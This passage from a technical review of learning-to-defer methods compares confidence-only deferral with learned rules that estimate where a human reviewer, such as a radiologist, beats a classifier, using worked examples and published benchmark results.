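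Deferring the 250 films on which the model is least confident is also optimal with the gently tracking radiologist, who has trouble with the same films as the model, but less of it. As the model's confidence rises from group to group, this radiologist's accuracy rises by less than the model's, so the radiologist's advantage over the model is largest (15 points) on the least confident films. The gain is half as large as with the even radiologist.

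The radiologist with the shared blind spot is no better than the model on the least confident films, so the 250 readings there do not improve system accuracy. The same number of readings on either of the two middle groups would have added 3.75 points. From the least confident group to the next, this radiologist's accuracy rises by 30 points and the model's by 15, which violates the condition for a threshold.

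The specialist is 28 points more accurate than the model on the films where the model is 70% accurate, and 2 points more accurate on the films where the model is least confident. Deferring on confidence alone therefore lowers the hospital's accuracy by 6.5 points, or 65 extra errors in 1,000 films.

Average accuracy does not predict this. If the hospital sent each radiologist 250 films at random, system accuracy would be 78.4% with any of the four. Confidence-only deferral does better than random selection for the even and gently tracking radiologists but worse for the other two, so comparing it with random deferral on a sample of labelled films would reveal both failures.

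The shortfall also depends on the deferral rate. If the hospital has time for half of the films, confidence-only deferral sends the specialist the two groups with the lowest confidence, and the shortfall drops from 6.5 points to 0.75. At a rate of 75%, the shortfall disappears because both rules leave the model only the films on which it is 95% accurate. With the shared blind spot, the shortfall is still 3.75 points at 50% and 1.25 points at 75%. Testing only one deferral rate can therefore make confidence-only deferral look much better or worse than it would at another rate.

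Even when confidence puts the films in the right order for review, the threshold can be wrong. Suppose reviews are free and unlimited, and the hospital sets the threshold from the gently tracking radiologist's average error of 15%. It then defers films with confidence below 0.85, which are the two lowest groups, and reaches 82.5% accuracy. But this radiologist is more accurate than the model on every group, so deferring all the films would raise accuracy to 85%. The threshold should be the confidence level at which the radiologist's accuracy exceeds the model's by the cost of a review. The radiologist's average accuracy gives the right threshold only if it is the same at every level of confidence.

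In all four examples, confidence identifies the group, so a rule based on confidence alone could match the optimum. For the specialist, that rule would defer the films with a confidence of 0.70 and keep the rest. The threshold is the problem, and the hospital can fix it with one accuracy figure for each level of confidence.

A fifth radiologist illustrates the other problem. In every group, half of the films are of adults and half are of children, and the model is equally accurate on both. This radiologist gets every adult film right but only 70% of the children's films. The radiologist's average accuracy is 85% at every level of confidence, so no rule based on confidence alone can beat a threshold, which gives 83.75%, as it did with the even radiologist. A rule that also used the patient's age would send the radiologist the adult films from the two lowest groups and reach 85.6%.

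*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) allows an error by the algorithm to count $\lambda$ times as much as a human one. The advantage of deferring is then $\lambda(1-p(x)) - (1-q(x))$, and a confidence threshold remains the best rule as long as the reviewer's accuracy rises no more than $\lambda$ times as fast as confidence. With the shared blind spot, confidence-only deferral is optimal if $\lambda$ is 2 or more. The radiologist makes as many errors as the model on the films where the model is least confident, but the hospital considers the radiologist's errors less serious.

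### Where the patterns come from

A reviewer whose errors are mostly slips is roughly equally accurate on all inputs. A clerk entering data from handwritten forms, for example, will occasionally hit the wrong key, about as often on an easy form as on one that is difficult for the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the input fully determines the answer and the reviewer always gets it right. Confidence-only deferral is then optimal whatever the pattern of the model's errors, provided the model's scores rank those errors correctly.

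Gentle tracking, where human accuracy rises slowly with model confidence, is likely when some cases are harder for both the model and the reviewer but the reviewer handles them better. A blurred film makes a fracture harder to see for the model and the radiologist, but the radiologist may have learned from many blurred films. The two patterns aren't sharply distinct in practice. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), Liu, Wei and colleagues found that human accuracy on small photographs rose by only 0.11 points for each point of machine confidence.

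A shared blind spot can arise because the case itself doesn't contain the answer. If 55% of patients with a certain kind of film have pneumonia and the film shows nothing that distinguishes them from the rest, nobody who sees only the film can be right more than 55% of the time. The classifier's low confidence is correct, but it is a reason to order another test rather than ask for another opinion. Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labels as one way to reduce noise in the answers, but a second reading of the same film can't add information the film lacks.

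A reviewer who gets 85% of such cases right must know something that the film doesn't show, such as the result of a blood test. Soen and colleagues likewise conclude that a deferral rule should send an ambiguous case to the expert only when the ambiguity gives the expert an advantage over the model.

People can also do worse than the model on the cases that are hardest for it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people correctly answered 28.4% of the questions on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, while the model correctly answered 37.7%.

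Errors in the reference answers can produce the same pattern. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider cases with randomly assigned labels. With $L$ classes, the model and the reviewer each match such a label with probability $1/L$, so a review brings no measurable benefit. The model's confidence is low on these cases, so a threshold still sends them to the reviewer. A rule trained on the reviewer's record can learn to leave them with the model, as it did in experiments on images.

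Letting the model keep these films instead of deferring them makes sense only if the reference labels are the right standard. When a hospital's records are wrong but the patient's condition is clear, a radiologist may be very useful on films where the records show no benefit. Suppose 20% of the yes-or-no labels for a group of films are reversed at random. True accuracies of 55% for the model and 85% for the radiologist would then appear as 53% and 71%, so the radiologist's 30-point advantage would look like 18 points. If such errors are concentrated among the films on which the model is least confident, a radiologist who is equally accurate on all films will seem to do worse on the same films as the model. The hospital should therefore check the labels for these films before it decides to stop deferring them.

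Specialists are more accurate on some cases than others because of their training or because they have information that matters for only some cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a reviewer that is almost perfect on some classes and close to guessing on the others, such as a network trained mainly on pictures of dogs. If the model is unsure about a picture of a cat, a confidence rule passes it to this reviewer, which is even less accurate on cats. Human accuracy can also vary by case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people labelling wildlife photographs made most of their errors on photographs that contained animals, so they were more useful on empty ones.

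Even when a reviewer's accuracy varies a great deal, modelling it may not help. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that if the reviewer's errors don't depend on any information the system has, the best estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is the same for every case. A learned rule then orders cases just as confidence does. A radiologist who makes more mistakes when tired fits this description unless the system has data on how long the radiologist has been working. A learned rule could use that data to predict the variation.

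Modelling the reviewer also adds little when an accurate model and an ideal reviewer work from the same information. The reviewer's chance of being right then depends only on how uncertain the answer is. The model's confidence already estimates that uncertainty, and a second estimate from the same data is unlikely to be better.

A reviewer's pattern of error can also change with the deferral rate. Raghu and colleagues treat human error as a function of effort, which may mean the time a doctor spends on a case or the number of doctors who look at it. When an algorithm takes over some cases, doctors can give each remaining case more attention. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone and 4% for the algorithm alone, and fell to about 3.5% when they divided the photographs between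 them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, which let the doctors concentrate on the rest.

Extra readings help more on some cases than on others. If three doctors make independent errors on a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right only 50% of the time, so is the majority. Extra readings therefore increase the reviewers' advantage on difficult but readable films and do nothing for films that don't contain the answer. If a hospital defers few enough films to give each one three readings, its reviewers' accuracy may vary more between films than it did with one reading each. Confidence could then be a worse way to choose which films to defer, even though the reviewers as a group have become more accurate.

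## Estimating where a particular reviewer beats the model

A system that defers by reviewer advantage has to estimate that advantage from past cases. The least demanding method needs three numbers per case and leaves the classifier unchanged, while the most demanding retrains the classifier on the reviewer's answers. These methods can improve on deferring by confidence alone only if the reviewer's errors follow a pattern that shows in the system's inputs and the hospital has enough records to find it.

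### One curve of reviewer accuracy

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) estimates how much better clinicians do than a diagnostic model at each value of the model's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for commercial models that a hospital can't modify (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, established by a biopsy for example, but not the image.

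CoDoC uses these records to estimate how common each combination of diagnosis and clinician's opinion is at each score. It then computes an "advantage function", which is positive at scores where deferring to the clinician should do better than keeping the model's answer. The designer chooses how to weigh sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system detects) against specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The output is one or more ranges of scores at which to defer. Google DeepMind (2023) illustrates a typical result, in which the system keeps the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers when it is in between.

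This resembles a confidence threshold, except that the range needn't be symmetric around 0.5. A yes-or-no model has the same confidence at a disease score of 0.2 as at 0.8. If radiologists are right on 90% of the films at 0.2 and 75% of those at 0.8, and the model is right on 80% of both, CoDoC can defer the films at 0.2 and keep the others. It could also correct the threshold for the specialist in the earlier example, who helped most at a middle level of confidence. It could not help with the radiologist who was better on adults than on children, because the model's scores were the same for both.

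The estimates are noisy when records are few. If a radiologist is right on 85% of 100 past films near some score and the model is right on 80%, the radiologist's estimated advantage is 5 points, but its standard error is also about 5 points, assuming their errors are independent. A search for the thresholds that did best on past cases will partly fit this noise, and several thresholds may tie. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores and uses separate validation cases to decide how much to smooth.

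Dvijotham and colleagues compared this smoothing with a plain threshold search. The two methods gave nearly identical results on a large set of tuberculosis X-rays from Bangladesh and on British mammograms, where the training records covered 12,169 cases and 243 cancers. On mammograms from New York, where the records included only 26 cancers, smoothing did better on new cases.

They also devised a test of whether any deferral rule based on the score alone could help. They allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them to the test cases themselves, which gives an optimistic limit on what such a rule can achieve. For the two most accurate of five commercial tuberculosis systems, even this limit was barely above the accuracy of the system alone. A hospital that gets this result can rule out every deferral rule based on the score alone, but not rules that also use the image.

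### A second model for the reviewer's errors

A rule that uses the image can treat films A and B differently even though the classifier has the same confidence in both. For their retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks, one to predict the classifier's errors and one to predict the doctors'. Both used the main classifier's internal representation of the photograph. The difference between the two predictions estimates the reviewer advantage for each photograph.

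To train the network to predict human error, they took photographs that at least two doctors had graded, split each photograph's grades into two equal groups and reduced each group to a yes-or-no verdict. The network learned to predict whether the two verdicts differed. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it measures disagreement among doctors in general, not the errors of a particular doctor. If all the doctors make the same mistake, they agree, and the photograph counts as easy.

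Disagreement rates are also on a different scale from error rates. Two doctors who each make independent errors on 10% of photographs disagree on 18%. If the classifier is wrong on 12% of the same photographs, the doctors are better, but subtracting their disagreement rate from the classifier's error rate makes them look worse. To model one reviewer properly, a hospital needs that reviewer's answers and the correct answers.

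Doctors had a lower error rate than the classifier on only about 5% of the photographs in the main test set, so there were few such cases for the networks to identify. Still, when Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by the two predictions, the classifier made no errors on the safest 44%, compared with the safest 35% when they ranked by the classifier's uncertainty alone. On a second test set with noisier reference answers, ranking by uncertainty produced a slightly larger error-free group, mainly because one of three training runs ranked two of the classifier's errors among its safest cases.

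Ranking photographs by the doctors' and the classifier's actual error rates on each one did much better than ranking them by predicted error rates. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictors could bring large gains. Better predictors probably can't close the whole gap, though, because actual errors include chance slips that nothing in the photograph would predict.

### Regression on who was right

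Jitkrittum and colleagues estimate the reviewer's advantage directly. Their Diff-01 method gives each past case a target of +1 if only the reviewer was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. A small network learns to predict this target by minimising squared error. Among cases like $x$, the target averages $q(x)-p(x)$, so the network's output estimates the reviewer's advantage. The system defers when this estimate exceeds the cost of a review. The method needs the reviewer's answer and the correct answer for each past case.

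Two variants use finer targets but require a reviewer who gives probabilities. The Diff-Prob target is the probability the reviewer gave to the correct class minus the probability the model gave it. MaxProb predicts the reviewer's confidence and subtracts the model's. It can be trained without knowing the correct answers, but it defers too readily to an overconfident reviewer. Both variants are more practical when the reviewer is a second model than when it is a radiologist, who would have to state probabilities for every film.

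The network's input determines which cases these methods can tell apart. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave it the model's probabilities for all the classes, but not the image. With 1,000 classes, these probabilities contain far more information than a confidence score. If nearly all the probability is spread over breeds of dog, the picture should go to a dog specialist, whereas a picture of a cat that leaves the model equally uncertain should not. With two classes, the probabilities amount to a single number, so Diff-01 can do no more than CoDoC's curve. To do better, a hospital with a yes-or-no classifier would have to add another input, such as the image or the patient's age.

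The target in Diff-01 is also very noisy. On a film that the radiologist has an 85% chance of reading correctly and the model 80%, the radiologist's advantage is 0.05, but the target's standard deviation is about 0.54 if their errors are independent. A flexible network can easily fit such noise. In one experiment, the reviewer was a network trained on every dog picture and 8% of the others, which made its strengths less predictable than those of a stricter specialist. Diff-01 overfitted and did poorly on new cases, even though its network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

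### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues turn the comparison between model and reviewer into a classification task. The task uses two copies of the past cases. In one, cases the model got right have high weights and the rest have low weights. In the other, the weights depend in the same way on the reviewer's answers. A small network learns to tell which copy a case came from, and the system defers the cases that look more typical of the reviewer's copy. The density ratio is the ratio between the weighted frequencies of a case in the two copies.

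If $s(x)$ is the network's output, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\ell(h(x),y)/\gamma}\,\lambda_{+}(s(x))\;+\;e^{-\ell(m,y)/\gamma_m}\,\lambda_{-}(s(x))\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss from an answer, $\lambda_+$ is the penalty for a low output, and $\lambda_-$ is the penalty for a high one. The temperatures $\gamma$ and $\gamma_m$ control how much less a wrong answer counts than a right one. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and both temperatures are 0.5, a case that the model or the reviewer got wrong has a weight of 0.14 in the corresponding copy, and a case they got right has a weight of 1.

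The classifier is right 60% of the time on films A and B, while the radiologist is right on 95% of films like A and 55% of films like B. With these weights, the best output is 0.41 for film A and 0.52 for film B. With a cutoff of 0.5, film A therefore goes to the radiologist and film B stays with the model.

The method is closely related to Diff-01 and can use the same records and inputs, so it can distinguish the same cases. Soen and colleagues prove that as the temperatures approach zero, with a squared penalty, their rule compares the advantage $q(x)-p(x)$ with a threshold proportional to $q(x)+p(x)$. This gives priority to cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the model. For example, the rule would defer a case where the reviewer has a 20% chance of being right and the model has a 10% chance before one where the chances are 90% and 60%, although deferring the second prevents three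 times as many errors on average.

With enough data, the method can lead to the best deferral decisions for right-or-wrong losses. But if reviews have a cost, this guarantee requires different temperatures for the model and the reviewer, and a hospital would have to retrain the network to change them. In their main experiments, Soen and colleagues kept the temperatures equal and moved only the threshold. They also used graded losses, which they could calculate because their reviewer was a second network that gave probabilities. A radiologist who gives one answer per film provides less information, so the method might not do as well.

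### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

All the methods so far keep the classifier fixed. Mozannar and Sontag train it together with the deferral rule by adding one more output, for deferral, to the usual output for each class. If $s_y$ is the softmax score for the correct class and $s_{\perp}$ the score for deferral, the loss on one case is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\perp}.$$

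If the reviewer got the case wrong, the loss is the ordinary training loss. If the reviewer got it right, a higher score for deferral also lowers the loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss makes each class score equal to the true probability of the class divided by $1+q(x)$, and the deferral score equal to $q(x)/(1+q(x))$. The system takes the option with the highest score. On film A, the classifier's answer scores 0.31 and deferral scores 0.49, so the system defers. On film B, the scores are 0.39 and 0.35, so the system uses the classifier's answer.

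A loss that leads to the best decisions in this way is called consistent. Mozannar and Sontag also tested an inconsistent loss that extends the approach of Madras and colleagues, and the resulting system never deferred. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so keeping a case always looked better than deferring it.

Joint training needs the input, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer for each training case. It can use everything in the input to predict the reviewer's accuracy, and it can also fit the classifier mainly to cases the reviewer gets wrong. But a consistent loss doesn't guarantee this specialisation. Mozannar and Sontag added a weight $\alpha$ that sets how much the classifier learns from cases the reviewer gets right. They tested it with a linear classifier on 200 random versions of their two-group problem. With $\alpha$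 set to 0, system accuracy was on average 6.4 points higher than when the classifier and the model of the reviewer were trained separately. At the higher values of $\alpha$ they tried, joint training only matched separate training.

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) explains that joint training can also damage the classifier when reviews have a fixed cost. With a cost of 0.1 and 100 classes, if a picture's class is certain but the reviewer always gets it wrong, the best score is only 0.10 for the correct class and 0.009 for each wrong class. Without the cost, the scores would be 1 and 0. A network trained on limited data can easily confuse classes whose scores are so close. With two classes and a cost of 0.05, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, so the problem is much smaller for a hospital with a yes-or-no classifier.

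Narasimhan and colleagues' remedy is to train without the cost of deferral and add it afterwards. The system then defers when the classifier's estimated chance of error is at least the reviewer's estimated chance of error plus the cost, so a hospital can change the cost without retraining. They prove that this rule's excess risk is at most twice the average error in the estimate of the reviewer's error rate, plus a term for errors in the class probabilities. Alternatively, the designer can freeze the class scores and retrain only the deferral score.

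### When the estimate adds nothing

Modelling the reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer's errors are unpredictable from the inputs. Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing a predictor of the reviewer's performance with a constant guess. If the predictor's squared error is no lower than the guess's, it has found no pattern that a deferral rule could use.

Even when a reviewer's accuracy varies between types of case, predicting it separately for each type can be only slightly better than predicting a constant. For a radiologist who is right on 85% of films, always predicting 0.85 gives an average squared error of 0.1275. If the radiologist is right on 98% of adults' films and 72% of children's, and the two are equally common, using the patient's age lowers the error by 13%. If the figures are 88% and 82%, it lowers the error by less than 1%, which a hospital could easily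 miss in a few hundred films.

Errors can be unpredictable because the reviewer uses information the system lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test for such information, which checks whether the reviewer's decisions still help predict the outcome once the recorded features are known. It tests whether emergency room physicians use information that a common risk score lacks when they decide whether to hospitalise patients. If patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes depending on what the physician decided, the physician probably has information beyond those features.

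Evidence that physicians have such knowledge is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't show which patients they will be right about. Suppose a physician is right about 99% of patients whose relatives provide useful information and 71% of the others. If the two groups are equally common and look the same in the records, the best estimate of the physician's accuracy is 85% for every patient, so the choice of which patients to refer still depends only on the model's confidence.

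A learned rule can still benefit from a reviewer's private information if the inputs show where that information matters. Mozannar and Sontag describe a cluster of cases that only the expert can classify, using extra information. The system can't work out the answers, but it may be able to recognise the cluster and defer it. In a hospital, what relatives say might matter mostly for patients over 80. A rule that used age could then defer those patients without knowing what their relatives had said.

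The estimate also adds little for the ideal reviewer mentioned earlier, whose probabilities match the true class probabilities. This reviewer always picks the most likely class, so when the classifier picks it too, both are equally likely to be right and deferral gains nothing. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that fresh data might still improve the estimate, but the gain would come from correcting the classifier's confidence, which a hospital could do without modelling the reviewer.

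### Why small records favour confidence

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound on the excess risk of Diff-01, the expected loss beyond that of the best deferral rule. In outline, with $n$ past cases, it is

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{A + K\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}}\,.$$

$A$ is the mean squared difference between the true advantage and the best approximation the chosen kind of network can produce. $N$ measures how many meaningfully different functions the network can represent, and $K$ is a constant. The full bound also has a term for the risk of an unlucky sample, which shrinks at the same rate as the term with $N$. A more flexible network reduces $A$ but increases $N$, so it needs more records.

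Because $n$ is under two square roots, halving the bound takes 16 times as many records, even if $A$ is zero. The bound is far too loose for planning, since guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 5 percentage points would take more than a billion records even if the network could represent only three functions. The printed version also seems to lack a term, because it allows $N$ to be counted so coarsely that $\log N$ is zero. The bound is useful mainly for showing how the two sources of error trade off.

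A simpler calculation gives more realistic numbers. Suppose a hospital divides its films into 20 equally common types and estimates the radiologist's accuracy on each type separately. It could instead use the radiologist's overall average for every type, as confidence-only deferral does when it sets a threshold. The separate estimates capture real differences between types, but each is based on only a twentieth of the records.

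For a radiologist who is right on 85% of films overall, the better choice depends on how much accuracy varies between types of film. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the separate estimates have a lower mean squared error only with more than about 2,700 films. If it is 13 points, about 125 films are enough. A hospital can therefore model a strong specialist from a small set of records, but for a reviewer whose accuracy varies little, confidence is the safer choice until the hospital has thousands of records. If staffing fixes the deferral rate, confidence-only deferral doesn't need any records of the reviewer.

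Mozannar and Sontag report a large effect of sample size, but their experiment doesn't compare learned deferral with confidence-only deferral. They simulated a reviewer for the CIFAR-10 photographs who was always right on five of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached a system accuracy of 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for a method they call "Confidence". That method, from Raghu and colleagues, also models the reviewer, so the result shows that joint training made better use of 2,000 images than another reviewer-aware method. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference to joint training fitting one network while the other method fits two.

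That experiment also assumed the reviewer had answered all 2,000 images. Hospitals often have many films with a known diagnosis but few that a particular radiologist has read. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, found that separate training does better when few cases have reviewer answers. Separate training can use every case with a known correct answer to train the classifier and needs the reviewer's answers only for the second network, whereas joint training in its basic form can use only the cases the reviewer has answered. Joint training improved when it started from a classifier trained on the cases without reviewer answers, but it still did worse than separate training when reviewer answers were scarce. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, adds that joint training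 has an advantage in principle, and that the size of this advantage depends on how complex the classifier is.

Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images. For another 50,000 they had no human labels, only the correct answers, so they trained a network to predict whether an average human annotator would be wrong and used its predictions for those images. Joint training then reached 96.3% system accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the method of Raghu and colleagues. But it deferred 48% of images, while the other method deferred 21%. The annotator alone was right on 95.2%, so the extra deferrals may account for part of the difference.

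A hospital can also collect records while the system is running. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model whose designer doesn't know in advance how accurate the model and the human experts are on different kinds of cases. The system learns this from human feedback, which arrives late and only for some cases. The hospital still has to send the radiologist some of the films the model would otherwise handle itself, or it will have records of her answers only on the films where the model is least confident.

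## Experiments comparing confidence with learned deferral

On tasks with real human answers, confidence-only deferral is about as accurate as the best learned methods. It is clearly less accurate than those methods when the reviewer is a simulated specialist or a second model trained to be good at only some classes.

### Nine tasks with human answers

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with six learned methods and one confidence-only rule. One learned method is Raghu and colleagues' separate model of the reviewer. Another uses a new joint-training loss that Mozannar and colleagues designed. When the reviewer is right on a training case, the system can lower this loss either by answering correctly or by deferring.

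The table gives system accuracy in percent. The last column takes whichever of the six learned methods did best on the test cases.

| Task | Test cases | Confidence-only | Separate reviewer model | New joint loss | Best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated specialist (CIFAR-10) | 12,000 | 74.7 | 62.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 200 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 2,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
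| Hate speech | 5,000 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 240 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 240 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 240 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 240 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 800 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Airspace opacity (X-ray) | 800 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

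Confidence-only deferral is 4.8 points behind the best learned method when deferring to the simulated specialist, which again guesses on five of the ten classes. The other nine tasks use human answers. Confidence-only deferral has the highest accuracy of all seven methods on four of them, which are hate speech and the three noisier versions of ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in 16 classes. On the other five, it trails the best learned method by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

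Even this comparison favours learned deferral, because it uses the best of six learned methods as judged by the test results, whereas a designer has to choose one in advance. Averaged over the nine human tasks, confidence-only deferral reaches 86.6%, the new joint loss 86.5% and the separate reviewer model 86.2%, and the other four learned methods score lower. Four of the nine tasks are versions of ImageNet-16H, but counting each dataset once gives similar averages, with 86.9% for confidence-only deferral and 86.8% for the new joint loss.

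The confidence-only rule did better than the separate reviewer model on six of the nine human tasks tested by Mozannar and colleagues. They nevertheless recommend trying the separate reviewer model first, and describe it as outperforming the confidence-only rule. The recommendation better fits their results on two artificial datasets for linear classifiers, where the separate reviewer model scored 91.8% against 88.2% for confidence on one and 83.6% against 79.7% on the other.

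It does not fit the simulated specialist, where the separate model scored 12.6 points below confidence. This is odd, since a specialist is the kind of reviewer that should be worth modelling. The simulated reviewer alone would be right 55% of the time, so the separate model improved on it by only 7 points. A network that overrated the reviewer on the five classes where the reviewer guesses would produce a result like this, but system accuracy alone can't confirm that explanation.

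### How much the small differences mean

Most of the differences on the human tasks are too small to rank the methods. Confidence's 0.7-point lead at noise level 110 amounts to fewer than two images per test set. Learned deferral's largest lead, on airspace opacity, is about 11 films out of 800. Mozannar and colleagues repeated each experiment on five random splits, which helps, but the five splits of ImageNet-16H all reuse the same 1,200 images. Their results table also has no margins of error. The benchmark is better evidence that learned deferral has no large advantage on these tasks than that confidence performs better.

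On ImageNet-16H, the joint-training loss of Mozannar and Sontag fell further behind confidence as image noise increased, trailing by 0.2 points at the lowest noise level, then 0.3, 1.8 and 4.9 points at the highest. Each method had about 840 training images. Joint training had to learn both the 16 classes and the reviewer's strengths from them, which is probably harder when the images are noisy.

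The confidence-only rule in this benchmark used the reviewer's answers. Mozannar and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize system accuracy on a validation set containing 10% of the cases, and they picked the best training epoch for every method by the same measure on the same set. On ImageNet-16H, the rule therefore needed about 120 human answers, while a learned method used about 960. The comparison is fair to the confidence-only rule, but it is weak evidence of how the rule would perform in a hospital that sets its threshold without any record of its radiologists' answers.

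Each method also chose its own deferral rate, without a penalty for deferring. Mozannar and colleagues found that the methods reached their highest accuracy when deferring different shares of cases, so some of a method's accuracy may have come from using the reviewer more. A hospital whose reviewers can read only a fixed number of cases would need to know each method's accuracy when it defers that number.

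The new joint loss has a setting, $\alpha$, that controls how far the classifier adapts to the reviewer. At low values the system behaves like confidence-only deferral, so with perfect tuning it should rarely do worse than that baseline. It did worse on five of the nine human tasks, by up to one point. Four of those five had validation sets of only 100 or 120 cases, probably too few to choose $\alpha$ well.

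On collapsed lung, four of the learned methods had exactly the same accuracy, 97.8%. Most likely they had all learned to send every film to the radiologist, in which case 97.8% is the radiologist's own accuracy and the results may not reflect how well the methods choose cases. On two further chest conditions, no method beat the human, and the new joint loss deferred every film, which gives the same accuracy as using no classifier.

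### The reviewer as a crowd

In most of these tasks, the "human reviewer" is many people rather than one. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) report in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that 2,571 people produced the human labels for CIFAR-10H. Each labelled 200 of the 10,000 images, so any complete set of human answers combines many people's work. For hate speech and the chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues drew one annotator's answer at random for each case.

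Pooling reviewers can hide specialists. Suppose half of the annotators are right on 99% of animals and 85% of vehicles, and the other half have the opposite strengths. The group averages 92% on both, so a learned rule can't exploit a difference in accuracy between animals and vehicles, although it could if it deferred to either half alone. The benchmark tests deferral to a typical member of a group, which differs from deferral to the one or two radiologists on duty at a hospital.

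In the hate speech data, the correct label is the annotators' consensus, so a reviewer who disagrees with the others is wrong by definition. Such errors will cluster on posts that divide people, and the model may well be unsure about the same posts. The reviewer would then look less useful on low-confidence cases than a moderator with a clear written policy would be.

### A dog specialist

Jitkrittum and colleagues built three situations where their ordering condition should fail, so deferring on confidence alone should do badly. In each, the reviewer was a second image network, usually a larger one.

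For the specialist test, the first model learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the reviewer learned from every picture in the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the others. Before training any deferral rule, Jitkrittum and colleagues estimated the possible gain by letting the system see the reviewer's confidence on every picture. A system in practical use would gain nothing from this, because the reviewer would already have done the work. The extra information helped a lot when the reviewer had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, but hardly at all when it had seen all of them. Rules trained on the reviewer's record recovered part of that gain without consulting the reviewer, mostly at low deferral rates.

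Jitkrittum and colleagues published these results as curves. Soen and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 25% of pictures deferred in the last four columns. Diff-01 is the regression that predicts which of the two parties was right.

| Non-dog pictures the reviewer saw | Model alone | Reviewer alone | Random deferral | Confidence | Diff-01 | Density-ratio rule |
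|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.6 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 4% | 67.6 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| 2% | 67.6 | 34.1 | 59.2 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 65.9 |

With a generalist reviewer, the learned rules in the table are 0.2 points ahead of confidence. With the 4% specialist, the density-ratio rule is 2.8 points ahead. At a deferral rate of 75%, confidence does worse with this specialist (48.3%) than picking pictures at random (49.2%).

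But with either specialist, every rule in the table is worse than never deferring. Dogs make up only about 12% of the pictures, so a system that must defer 25% has to send the specialist at least as many pictures without dogs as with them. On pictures without dogs, the 4% specialist is right 38.3% of the time and the model 67.1%. These figures and the overall accuracies imply that the specialist is right on about 79% of dogs and the model on about 71%. A system that deferred all the dog pictures and no others would reach about 68.5%, one point more than the model alone.

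The size of the failure therefore depends on who sets the deferral rate. If 25% is compulsory, the confidence rule loses almost three points of accuracy. If designers can tune the threshold on past cases, as Mozannar and colleagues did, they can set the confidence rule to never defer, which makes it about one point less accurate than a system that defers only the dogs. A curve of accuracy against deferral rate doesn't separate these two cases, because it includes rates that no sensible designer would choose.

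The learned rule's advantage also depended on how specialized the reviewer was. When the reviewer had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, Diff-01 overfitted, as described earlier.

### Noisy labels and rare classes

In the label-noise test, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Both networks learned from these labels, so they were inaccurate on the affected classes. Deferring on confidence sent those pictures to a reviewer that did no better. The learned rules left the lowest-confidence pictures to the first model and sent others to the reviewer. This gave higher accuracy than deferring on confidence over a wide range of deferral rates.

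Soen and colleagues found a less clear difference in a similar test. They randomised the labels of ten classes but trained the deferral rules on clean records and tested them on clean pictures. At a deferral rate of 50%, confidence reached 61.3% and the learned rule Diff-01 reached 61.2%. Noisy training labels therefore do not always make confidence a worse choice than Diff-01.

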